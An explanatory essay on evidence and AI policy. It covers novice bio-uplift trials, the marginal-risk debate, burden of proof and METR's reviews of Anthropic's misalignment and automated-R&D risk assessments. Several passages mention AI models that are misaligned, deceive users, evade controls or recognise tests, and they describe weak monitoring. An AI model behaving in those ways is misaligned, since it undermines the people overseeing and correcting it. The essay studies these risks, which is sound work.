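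In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity group SecureBio and their co-authors analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models might do little about a lack of hands-on skill, but they can correct wrong advice, so the trial's result may not hold for newer models. Only a new trial could show whether beginners would now succeed more often.

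Newer results appear less comforting. In the same reply to critics, Amodei cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for Anthropic's safeguards.

Even a large uplift would not translate directly into harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably thought that much of the risk comes from people who don't need the help, or that other obstacles would remain. The doubling is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the same forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks.

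### How much proof should a rule require?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of harm governments should have before they restrict AI. Some argue that rules should target *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to models whose weights anyone can download. They found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

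Restrictions have drawbacks even when the danger turns out to be imaginary. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some students and doctors, and expensive requirements favour the largest companies. Policymakers can try to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. For example, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities. They prefer policies that make society more resilient whatever happens, such as better defences against cyberattacks and disease.

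Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that demand a high standard of proof are likely to neglect real risks. Evidence about AI's dangers is biased, because companies control much of it and researchers study familiar, easily measured harms first. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. Companies that face no rules until someone proves harm also have little reason to help anyone look for it.

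An uplift study can supply evidence of marginal risk before anyone gets hurt, so people who ask for such evidence are not necessarily asking for victims. But comparing each model only with what is already available would not reveal the full increase in risk over several releases. If five successive models each add 20% to what people could do with the previous one, every release looks like a small step, yet the total is about 2.5 times the original level.

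The novice trial could support either side. Someone who favoured restrictions in early 2025 because o3 outscored virologists would have overestimated how much such models helped beginners. But models' advice has improved since the trial, so anyone who concluded from it that models don't help beginners would be relying on outdated evidence.

The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and some harms may no longer be preventable, especially if capabilities improve suddenly. The report's 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect when specific evidence of risk appears, or developers can be required to provide evidence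 of safety before release.

Researchers agree more about gathering evidence than about what to do in the meantime. Casper and colleagues want rules whose main purpose is to produce information, such as duties to report incidents. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also argue that policy should both respond to evidence and speed up its production. The remaining dispute is about who bears the burden of proof until the evidence arrives. It seems fair to put that burden on critics when the harm is reversible and on developers when it could be catastrophic, because developers have better access to the evidence and nobody can correct a catastrophic mistake afterwards.

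A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress became the subject of this dispute in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that this would set an enormously high bar. Such a standard protects companies from speculative orders, but if "imminent" means an attack is already under way, the government could act only when it was nearly too late.

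### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's assessments show that a finding of low risk can depend on how capable the models are. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend (*misalignment*). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low".

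Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the assessment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on evidence that its training had produced well-aligned models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

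The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it requested only minor changes and removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason a risk is low matters, as this invented calculation illustrates. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and can get past the safeguards.

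| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is capable enough | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it is misaligned, if capable | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 5% |

The risk rises fiftyfold even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. The earlier model's clean record would have given little warning of this, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether or not it is misaligned. Smaller lapses, such as deceiving a user or evading a control, are more informative because weaker models can already commit them.

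Anthropic argues, among other things, that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. That experience is some evidence, because researchers examined those models closely and did not merely wait for disasters. But the company says its assessment is limited, partly because capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and because models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

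Limited capability is unlikely to remain a good argument for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long skilled people take to do the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Success at software tasks is not the same as the ability to cause a catastrophe, but at that pace an assessment that relies on models being too weak to cause one needs frequent renewal. METR published its October review about three months after the release of the latest models it covered, which is nearly one doubling period.

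Kinniment and colleagues also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, because models are becoming too capable for the tests. If developers can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they need better evidence about its alignment and their safeguards. METR found Anthropic's case weakest on both. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

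In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from models that speed up AI research, this time with access to extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.
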